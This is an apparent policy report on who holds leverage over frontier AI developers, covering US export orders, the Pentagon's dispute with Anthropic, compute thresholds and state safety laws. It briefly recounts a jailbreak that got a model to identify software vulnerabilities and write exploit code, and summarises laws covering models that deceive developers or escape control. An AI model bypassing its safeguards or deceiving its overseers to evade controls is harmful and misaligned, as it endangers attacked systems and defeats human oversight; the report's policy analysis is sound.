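# Who has regulatory leverage over frontier AI developers: national governments, the European Union or the firms themselves

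## What counts as leverage over a frontier AI developer?

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These models can write prose and software, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers usually sell access to them over the internet. Few companies can afford to build one. At the end of 2026, the American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, cites a June 2026 count of at least seven Chinese developers with strong models.

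The pace of new models matters to anyone hoping to influence a release. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Indian daily Amar Ujala, counted 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between January and 18 November 2026, or nearly one a week. Within ten days that November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

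OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of trackers from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. In July 2026, China had only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres running or under construction, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

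Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Google is the biggest exception, with about a quarter of the world's total. Meta also owns chips on a large scale, and SpaceX has its own data centre in Tennessee, Colossus 2, which Epoch AI calls the world's largest for AI. Developers that rent chips depend on the owners for access to them.

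Customers are much more scattered. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*, though the revenue is lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. So for most governments, a frontier developer is only a foreign seller. Even a local data centre may not help them much. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the territory where a firm is headquartered from the one where the work takes place, and warn that neither connection alone gives a government control.

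### A changed decision

Leverage is the ability to make a developer take a decision it would not otherwise have taken. This is narrower than the usual academic notion of power. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, count as power anything by which a state or an AI firm can influence, constrain or enable the other, including subsidies and favourable rules. On the narrower definition, a law that only requires what every developer already does gives lawmakers no leverage.

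Legal authority also does not amount to leverage if nobody expects its holder to use it. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, treats state control as requiring both ability and will, so a government that could act but has credibly committed not to leaves companies as free as one that cannot act. That seems right, though an unused power can still change a company's decision if the company believes the threat. Leverage is therefore better judged by how companies behave than by the number of orders or fines.

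Three episodes from 2026, all in Fried's account, show that authority and leverage do not always go together. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own non-citizen staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic publicly disputed the grounds, but it could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. This is a clear case of leverage, since the company complied to its own detriment despite objecting.

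Earlier in the year the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When Anthropic refused, the government told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. By the time Fried wrote, the government had used a great deal of authority without getting the decision it wanted.

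Officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to, and OpenAI accepted a rollout under government supervision. This may show leverage without a formal order, but OpenAI might have staggered the release for its own reasons. Most claims about leverage have this problem, because nobody can observe what a company would otherwise have done. Public objection followed by costly compliance is good evidence of leverage. A company's statement that it welcomes a rule is weak evidence, since it may have planned to do the same thing anyway.

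### Four means of pressure

An outsider can put pressure on a developer through jurisdiction over its people and assets. Courts and agencies can fine a company, search its offices, bar its staff from certain activities or seize its property. They can do this most easily where the staff and property are, which gives an advantage to the home government, meaning that of the country where the developer has its headquarters, staff and main assets. A foreign government can use these powers only against what the developer has in its territory, which may be just a sales office.

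Control over market access gives a regulator leverage because it can set conditions for selling in its territory or withdraw permission to sell there. The developer then weighs those conditions against the income from that market. The European Union's AI Act, a law that sets duties for companies offering AI models in the Union, relies mainly on this kind of leverage. The leverage depends on how much the developer earns or hopes to earn in the market, so a rule in a large, rich market can influence a company that has no significant assets there.

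One form of leverage is control over the inputs that developers get from suppliers. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of chips, electricity and capital, and very few companies supply the chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Governments can restrict the sale or rental of chips. A US rule of November 2026, which ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* discusses, requires licences for chips bound for five more countries and caps the computing power rented to Chinese firms.

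Electricity is a cruder tool. Singh and Reuel suggest that a state could cut a developer off from the grid or threaten to, and they cite a forecast that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double the present amount. Capital is also a source of leverage because developers cannot pay for their expansion out of earnings. Private companies control some of these inputs too, and they are not always neutral suppliers. Google, which competes with other developers, had nearly 100 outside customers for its own AI chips in November, according to Shivam's *AI in 2026* (2026).

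Information such as a failed safety test, an incident report or a document from a lawsuit can put pressure on a developer by driving away customers, alarming investors or persuading a judge that the company knew of a danger. Researchers, journalists and former employees can use this leverage without holding public office, but they have difficulty getting the information. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training data, which Singh and Reuel cite as an example of how secrecy hinders oversight. A law that compels disclosure can therefore give outsiders some leverage even if it forbids nothing.

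### What a developer decides, and how it can reply

Pressure on a developer has to affect a decision, such as whether to train a model, use it internally (before or without releasing it to customers), release it, or withdraw it after release. The four means do not affect all of these decisions equally. Denying chips can stop a training run, but closing a market cannot do so directly, since a company may train a model that it never intends to sell there. The June order mainly affected a released model, but it also affected internal use because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

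A developer can limit a model's release without withholding it entirely. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released together in November, are the same underlying model, according to TecAdmin. Anthropic sells Fable generally but offers Mythos, which has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted. Outsiders may press for this kind of arrangement rather than a ban.

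A developer can withdraw a model only while it keeps the model on computers it controls. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Once people have downloaded copies, an order to withdraw the model cannot recall those copies, whoever issues it.

A company under pressure can comply, move the activity somewhere the rule does not reach, or leave the market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the choice as a game played in turns. A government decides whether to regulate, and if it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies can still leave the market after that.

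Let *c* be the cost of complying with a rule, *m* the cost to the company of moving the regulated activity elsewhere (including any penalties it expects would still apply), and *v* the profit it would lose by leaving the market. A company that cares only about money complies when *c* is smaller than both *m* and *v*. A regulator can raise *m* by extending its reach abroad, or lower *c* by asking for less, but it has little control over *v*, which is small for a small country. For a home government both *m* and *v* are very large, because escaping it would mean moving researchers, contracts and data centres. The threat to relocate still has some effect, and Singh and Reuel think the threat alone may deter strict oversight.

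The model leaves out a good deal. Anthropic lost government business and ended up in court against its own government after refusing the Pentagon's terms, and it isn't obvious that a company seeking only profit would have refused. Companies can also fight a rule in court or lobby against it, which can delay the choice or change its terms.

Leaving a market is an awkward case for the definition. Google left China rather than obey its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple have delayed or skipped launches of AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. In each case the rules changed the company's decision about where to sell, but not necessarily the product or the company's conduct elsewhere. That may be enough if the regulator wanted to protect local users, but it achieves very little if the regulator wanted a safer model, and a less careful competitor may take over the customers.

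### Compute thresholds

A law aimed at frontier developers has to say which models it covers, and lawmakers have often done this using training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point; *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives 3.5 × 7.1 as an example. FLOPS, with a capital S, instead measures a machine's speed in operations per second.

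The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at full theoretical speed, roughly 10²⁰ operations per second, would pass 10²⁵ in about 28 hours and 10²⁶ in under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so they would take longer.

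Lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure because it is a number that a developer can estimate before training begins, when there is no model whose capabilities can be tested. Cloud companies can also observe roughly how much computing power a customer uses, so *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed requiring them to identify customers who approach a threshold, much as banks must identify theirs.

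A tenfold change in a law's training-compute threshold makes a large difference to which developers it covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ operations and only two exceeded 10²⁶. A year earlier, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had placed the frontier between those two figures.

A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As training runs grow, a threshold that once covered only frontier models comes to cover many ordinary ones. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold, and a developer who wants to avoid the law can deliberately stay below it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* adds that most commercial developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to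 estimate it.

Regulators can fix some of these problems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold without a full new law. Regulators could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold at one tenth of that run would cover a fairly stable 14 to 16 models, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. This would account for growing training runs but not for small, efficient models, which regulators would have to test for what they can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have separate functions and cannot replace one another.

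### Who has which means

An entry in the table means only that the actor has something of that kind to use.

| Actor | People and assets | Market access | Inputs | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Headquarters, staff and data centres of US developers | Federal contracts; export permission | Chip export controls | Testing; investigations |
| US states | Headquarters in California; data centres in many states | Conditions on sales to residents | Electricity and building permits | Disclosure laws; state courts |
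| European Union | Local offices and subsidiaries | AI Act | Data-centre sites; chipmaking machines | Documents owed to regulators |
| China | Headquarters and staff of Chinese developers | Approval to offer models in China | Domestic chips, electricity, state capital | Filings and security reviews |
| Smaller countries | Local offices and data centres | Conditions on local sales | Sites and investment funds; chip production in Taiwan | Public testing institutes in some countries |
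| Companies | Their own staff, models and contracts | Choice of where and to whom to sell | Chips, cloud capacity, investment | Published test results and safety policies |

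## What can the US federal government make a developer do?

The US federal government can stop an American frontier developer's exports, cancel its contracts and prosecute its managers, and the developer can hardly move out of its reach. This is the argument that the home government has the strongest leverage, and the events of 2026 mostly support it, with a large exception at the Pentagon.

No federal statute on frontier models existed in December 2026. Officials therefore sometimes asked developers to act voluntarily, and otherwise used laws that Congress had written for other purposes, such as keeping military technology from adversaries and sabotaged equipment out of government systems.

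### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable went on general sale, while Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The later 5.2 versions were released on much the same terms. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and outside testers had helped the company attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, for thousands of hours in total.

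Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of those safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's order to their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, the company received the Commerce Department's letter cutting foreign nationals off from both models. It took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern.

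Export controls are usually published rules that list an item and the countries it may not go to without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export needs a licence. BIS does not have to publish a draft, invite comments or persuade a judge first. A company that has received a letter cannot claim it was unaware of the requirement, and a wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

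The ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". Many people also reach a model through another company's software. The law firm briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from Greenberg Traurig, points out that internal tools and autonomous agents may pass on requests from foreign staff without anyone logging in to the developer's site.

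In its public objection, Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model impossible to trick. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but the government's letter contained no evidence to counter them.

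Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than Fable, therefore came back first, for American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to the general public around the world the next day.

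Anthropic made one technical change, adding a new classifier, a small AI system that watches a conversation and blocks dangerous requests. The company says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks (methods of getting round safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter made the withdrawal of the controls depend on commitments to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

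The shutdown was a result of leverage, and the classifier probably was too, because Anthropic regarded the behaviour it blocks as routine defensive work and annoyed paying customers by blocking it. The promises are harder to judge, because Anthropic describes them as a mixture of new proposals and nearly two years of existing cooperation, and it might have made some of them anyway.

The legal basis was weaker than the result suggests. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the 12 June letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Regulation 744.22(b) lets BIS demand a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

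Neither fits easily. Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology; a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only model weights. BIS had also told companies in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which implies that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. A rule about hostile intelligence services is also an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners, including citizens of allies such as Canada.

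Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Now that the order has been withdrawn, the suit has little left to stop, and a court may never rule on that argument. For developers, this is about as bad as losing the case, because BIS can send the same letter again without having defended the first one.

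### A request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners. Before the launch, the company had shown the government what the model could do. It limited the release because officials asked, and it told them which partners were taking part. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" toward wider availability within weeks. The request needed no legal basis, but it also gave OpenAI no formal safeguards, such as a written decision it could appeal.

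There is some evidence that OpenAI would not have chosen the delay itself. According to Sobhan, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the process "isn't quite" the one the company thought optimal, and he would have had little reason to complain if the company had planned the delay. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, to withdraw a product already on sale, and Mayer Brown warned that other AI companies could face the same treatment. A request that follows such an order puts some pressure on a company to comply, even if nobody mentions the order. On balance the episode looks like leverage, though of a kind that depends on companies remembering what happened to Anthropic.

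### Testing before release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It also created a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it cannot oblige a private company to hand over a model unless a statute authorizes it.

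At the pace of releases in 2026, a developer that waits thirty days while its competitors do not may lose customers, so a purely voluntary scheme ought to attract only companies that expect something in return. One possible return is protection from a later order, but cooperation did not protect Anthropic. Commerce pulled Fable three days after its launch, even though the government had helped test the model's safeguards beforehand. Developers also had a reason to stay on good terms with Commerce, because after 12 June they knew it could pull a model. By the end of the month, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to show the government their models early. The letter probably influenced them more than any incentive in the executive order.

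The government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small technical body in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a release. Its influence comes from its findings, because a developer that learns of a flaw from CAISI has a strong reason to fix it before CAISI tells someone with legal powers.

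According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new Fable safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department had ordered the withdrawal of a model whose original safeguards its own specialists rated highly. Anthropic had an interest in reporting this praise, and it does not say when the researchers reached this opinion or what reservations they had. Still, the sequence of events suggests that Amazon's warning prompted the order, rather than the government's own testing programme.

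### The Pentagon's contracts

A government can also press a developer as a customer. According to Anthropic's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Defense Department started to use Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government work. That September it demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If this account is accurate, the Pentagon got most of what it asked for through ordinary contract bargaining, before anyone made a threat.

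The threat concerned the last two restrictions. On 4 March 2026, after talks had failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified Anthropic that it had been designated a supply chain risk under two statutes. Such a designation lets the government forbid its contractors and their subcontractors to use a developer's products in government work, so the developer risks losing business with them as well as its own government contracts.

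Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the one made under a military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252. She found that it violated the statute, and also the Constitution because the government was retaliating against the company for its public criticism. She wrote that officials had wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

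The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which allows the exclusion of suppliers who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must imply malice because it is listed beside sabotage, but the majority read it as covering any control over how the product behaves. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law applies to what a company does, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the statute addresses.

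Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by a law firm, notes that the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude once installed. The majority still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Any company that sells an AI model trained it and can update it, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could designate any developer whose terms it dislikes, subject to the statute's other requirements.

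Those requirements barely slowed the department. FASCSA normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond before it is designated, but the court excused the shortened procedure as urgent because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The court also dismissed the free-speech claim, finding that Hegseth had reacted to the failed negotiations rather than to Anthropic's public statements. Judge Lin, ruling on the parallel designation, had found the opposite.

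The litigation was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court, and on 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

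Meanwhile, the designation stands. The Pentagon is removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not stop other federal agencies from buying it. Anthropic puts its losses in the billions of dollars, though no court has checked that figure. Investors did not seem to mind much. On 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq, the most any stock market listing has raised, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

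Anthropic has not given up the two restrictions. The same administration had more leverage over the company in June, because Commerce could make it a crime to keep serving foreign users. The Pentagon could only stop buying from Anthropic and stop others from using Claude on its behalf, and a developer with enough private revenue can withstand that. A smaller company, or one that sold mainly to the military, might well have given in. The designation may also have influenced developers that never received one, but they would be unlikely to say so.

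### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has moved more slowly. On 30 September 2026, one of its officials confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices and lets the FTC demand documents and sworn answers. A company can contest such a demand in court, which gives it more protection than Anthropic had on 12 June.

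An inquiry can give the commission leverage even though it does not order anyone to change a product, because the documents the commission collects may later support a lawsuit or a settlement with conditions that last for years. No developer is known to have changed a decision because of this inquiry, but it only became public in the autumn, so little effect could be expected by December.

### Fast, and without a stated standard

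The main objection is to how the government decided, more than to what it decided. No published rule specified what level of cyber capability, or what weakness in a safeguard, would lead to a ban. Lutnick said afterwards that officials had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but a developer cannot test a model against that standard. Commerce did not announce that it would treat the next company the same way, and the conditions it attached to the withdrawal apply only to Anthropic.

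Officials could use such powers for political ends. When the Commerce letter arrived, Anthropic was already suing the administration over the Pentagon's blacklisting, and Judge Lin later found that officials in that dispute had acted to punish the company. No court has found the same about the export order. Officials also held back a model from OpenAI, a competitor, which is some evidence against a political motive, but they did so by request rather than by order. Without written reasons, an outsider cannot tell whether the difference came from the models or from the companies' standing in Washington. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described the American ability to cut off access as a "kill switch".

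Defenders of the June order can reply that it worked within hours. If a model on general sale helped people break into power grids, a process with notice, comments and a hearing would leave it available for weeks or months. The D.C. Circuit took nearly seven months to decide the Pentagon case. Anthropic protested the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a fair and transparent process set out in law.

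That reply is right that the government needs a fast power, but this doesn't justify the way Commerce used this one. An order can take effect in an evening whether or not the danger is real. Here the public evidence, nearly all of it from Anthropic, suggests that the danger was small. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities, and it stayed available throughout. An agency can also act first and still explain itself within days, so that a court can review its reasons.

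Commerce could fix part of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control on models with those features, in a category of the export rules reserved for new technologies. Every developer would then know roughly which models were covered.

### What Congress could add

The deeper problem with export law is that it governs only exports, and no regulation can change that. The June letter shut down a model inside the United States only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones. A developer that had checked its customers' nationality in advance could have kept serving Americans, and its American staff could have kept using the model internally. Such letters will achieve less as companies prepare for them. Export law is also badly suited to the risk that a model causes harm while it is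 still inside the company that developed it.

A statute could reach those cases directly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys bills that include the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The planned AI Kill Switch Act would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown once a system has caused a catastrophic incident. Acting on a prediction, rather than waiting for an incident, can prevent a disaster, but it invites disputes like the one over Fable, in which the two sides disagree about how dangerous a model is.

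Other proposals would strengthen weaker tools. Senator Mark Warner wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, to run a process for testing and verifying models. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report serious incidents promptly, including the loss of control over AI agents. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go furthest by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.

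None of these had become law by December 2026, partly because Republicans controlled Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they led both chambers for two years and mostly concentrated on supporting innovation. President Trump resisted anything that might slow the industry. In March, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to address children's safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. AP's account of the framework does not mention catastrophic risks from frontier models. In September, the administration turned instead to a voluntary accord with the companies.

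Supporters of regulation also disagree about whether a federal law should displace stricter state laws and which committee should write it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. Members of Congress also introduced the bills only months before the election at the start of November, the FRONTIER Act in June and the superintelligence ban in September.

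That election gave Democrats both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Voters seem to want action. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But Senate Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and Democrats would be eleven votes short in the Senate and about thirty short in the House.

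Any frontier statute in the next two years therefore needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes this as a reason to pass a light-touch law. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at an institute that favours compulsory audits of developers, is more hopeful about federal rules than she was a year ago. She told AP this is partly because several states have begun passing their own AI laws, which puts pressure on Congress to act.

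## How far can California and other US states go alone?

While Congress debated its bills, California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), calls the result "essentially a national framework".

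California has the strongest claim to regulate frontier AI developers, because four of them have their headquarters there and its courts have power over them. New York and Illinois base their claims more on developers' use of their markets. New York's law applies to developers that make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both states can enforce judgments even against a developer with no property in either, because the US Constitution requires courts in other states to honour them.

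Leaving the three states is a poor option for developers. Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The lawmakers had an incentive to estimate high, but few developers would give up even half that much business to avoid publishing documents.

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" to describe how California's car exhaust limits spread beyond the state. California had bad smog and set stricter limits than the rest of the country. Carmakers built cars that met the limits so they could sell there, and then had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. Other states adopted California's rules, and federal standards later moved towards them.

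A state's disclosure rules reach other states more easily than its exhaust limits do. A carmaker can build a dirtier car for Texas, but anyone can read a safety document that an AI developer publishes on its website, and the developer usually sells the same model in all 50 states.

The car example also shows how much a state depends on Congress. California could set its own exhaust limits only because the federal Clean Air Act let it apply for waivers, and in June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three of them. No federal statute gives California a similar right for AI, but the state hasn't needed one so far because Congress has not passed a law that overrides the state's AI rules.

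### SB 53, RAISE and SB 315

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it amended in early 2026 to match California's law more closely. Illinois adopted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026.

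| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Fullest duties apply to | Developers with revenue over $500 million | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
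| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

A developer faces the fullest duties only if it meets both the training compute and revenue tests, and it is hard to say how many do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by a Washington think tank, found only three models above 10²⁶ operations in Epoch AI's list as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. On that count, the laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI. The count is probably too low, because the list relies on estimates and the California and Illinois laws also count compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

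The central duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's public archive of AI laws, lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the developer secures its model weights, when it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

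SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not set a maximum acceptable risk. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, and the state can then hold the developer to them.

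The duty to report incidents is narrower than the deadlines in the table suggest. In California and Illinois, a developer has to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model only if it leads to death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A California State Assembly analysis records that lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the authorities.

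New York gave more power to officials. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under the act. That power could matter more than anything else in the act, since an office with staff and rulemaking power can respond to a new kind of incident without asking the legislature for another law.

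Illinois went furthest on outside checks. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

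An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the act, which includes following the developer's own framework. A developer with lax thresholds could therefore pass the audit by following them. Still, the audit should make it harder for a developer to publish a strict framework and then ignore it, which outsiders have little chance of detecting on their own.

### Small fines

The penalties are tiny compared with the companies' finances. New York and Illinois can demand at most $3 million for a repeat violation. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, roughly the smallest subject to the fullest duties, takes in that much in a little over two days, and one with $5 billion does so in about five hours. Anthropic's share listing in November raised about 27,000 times the maximum penalty.

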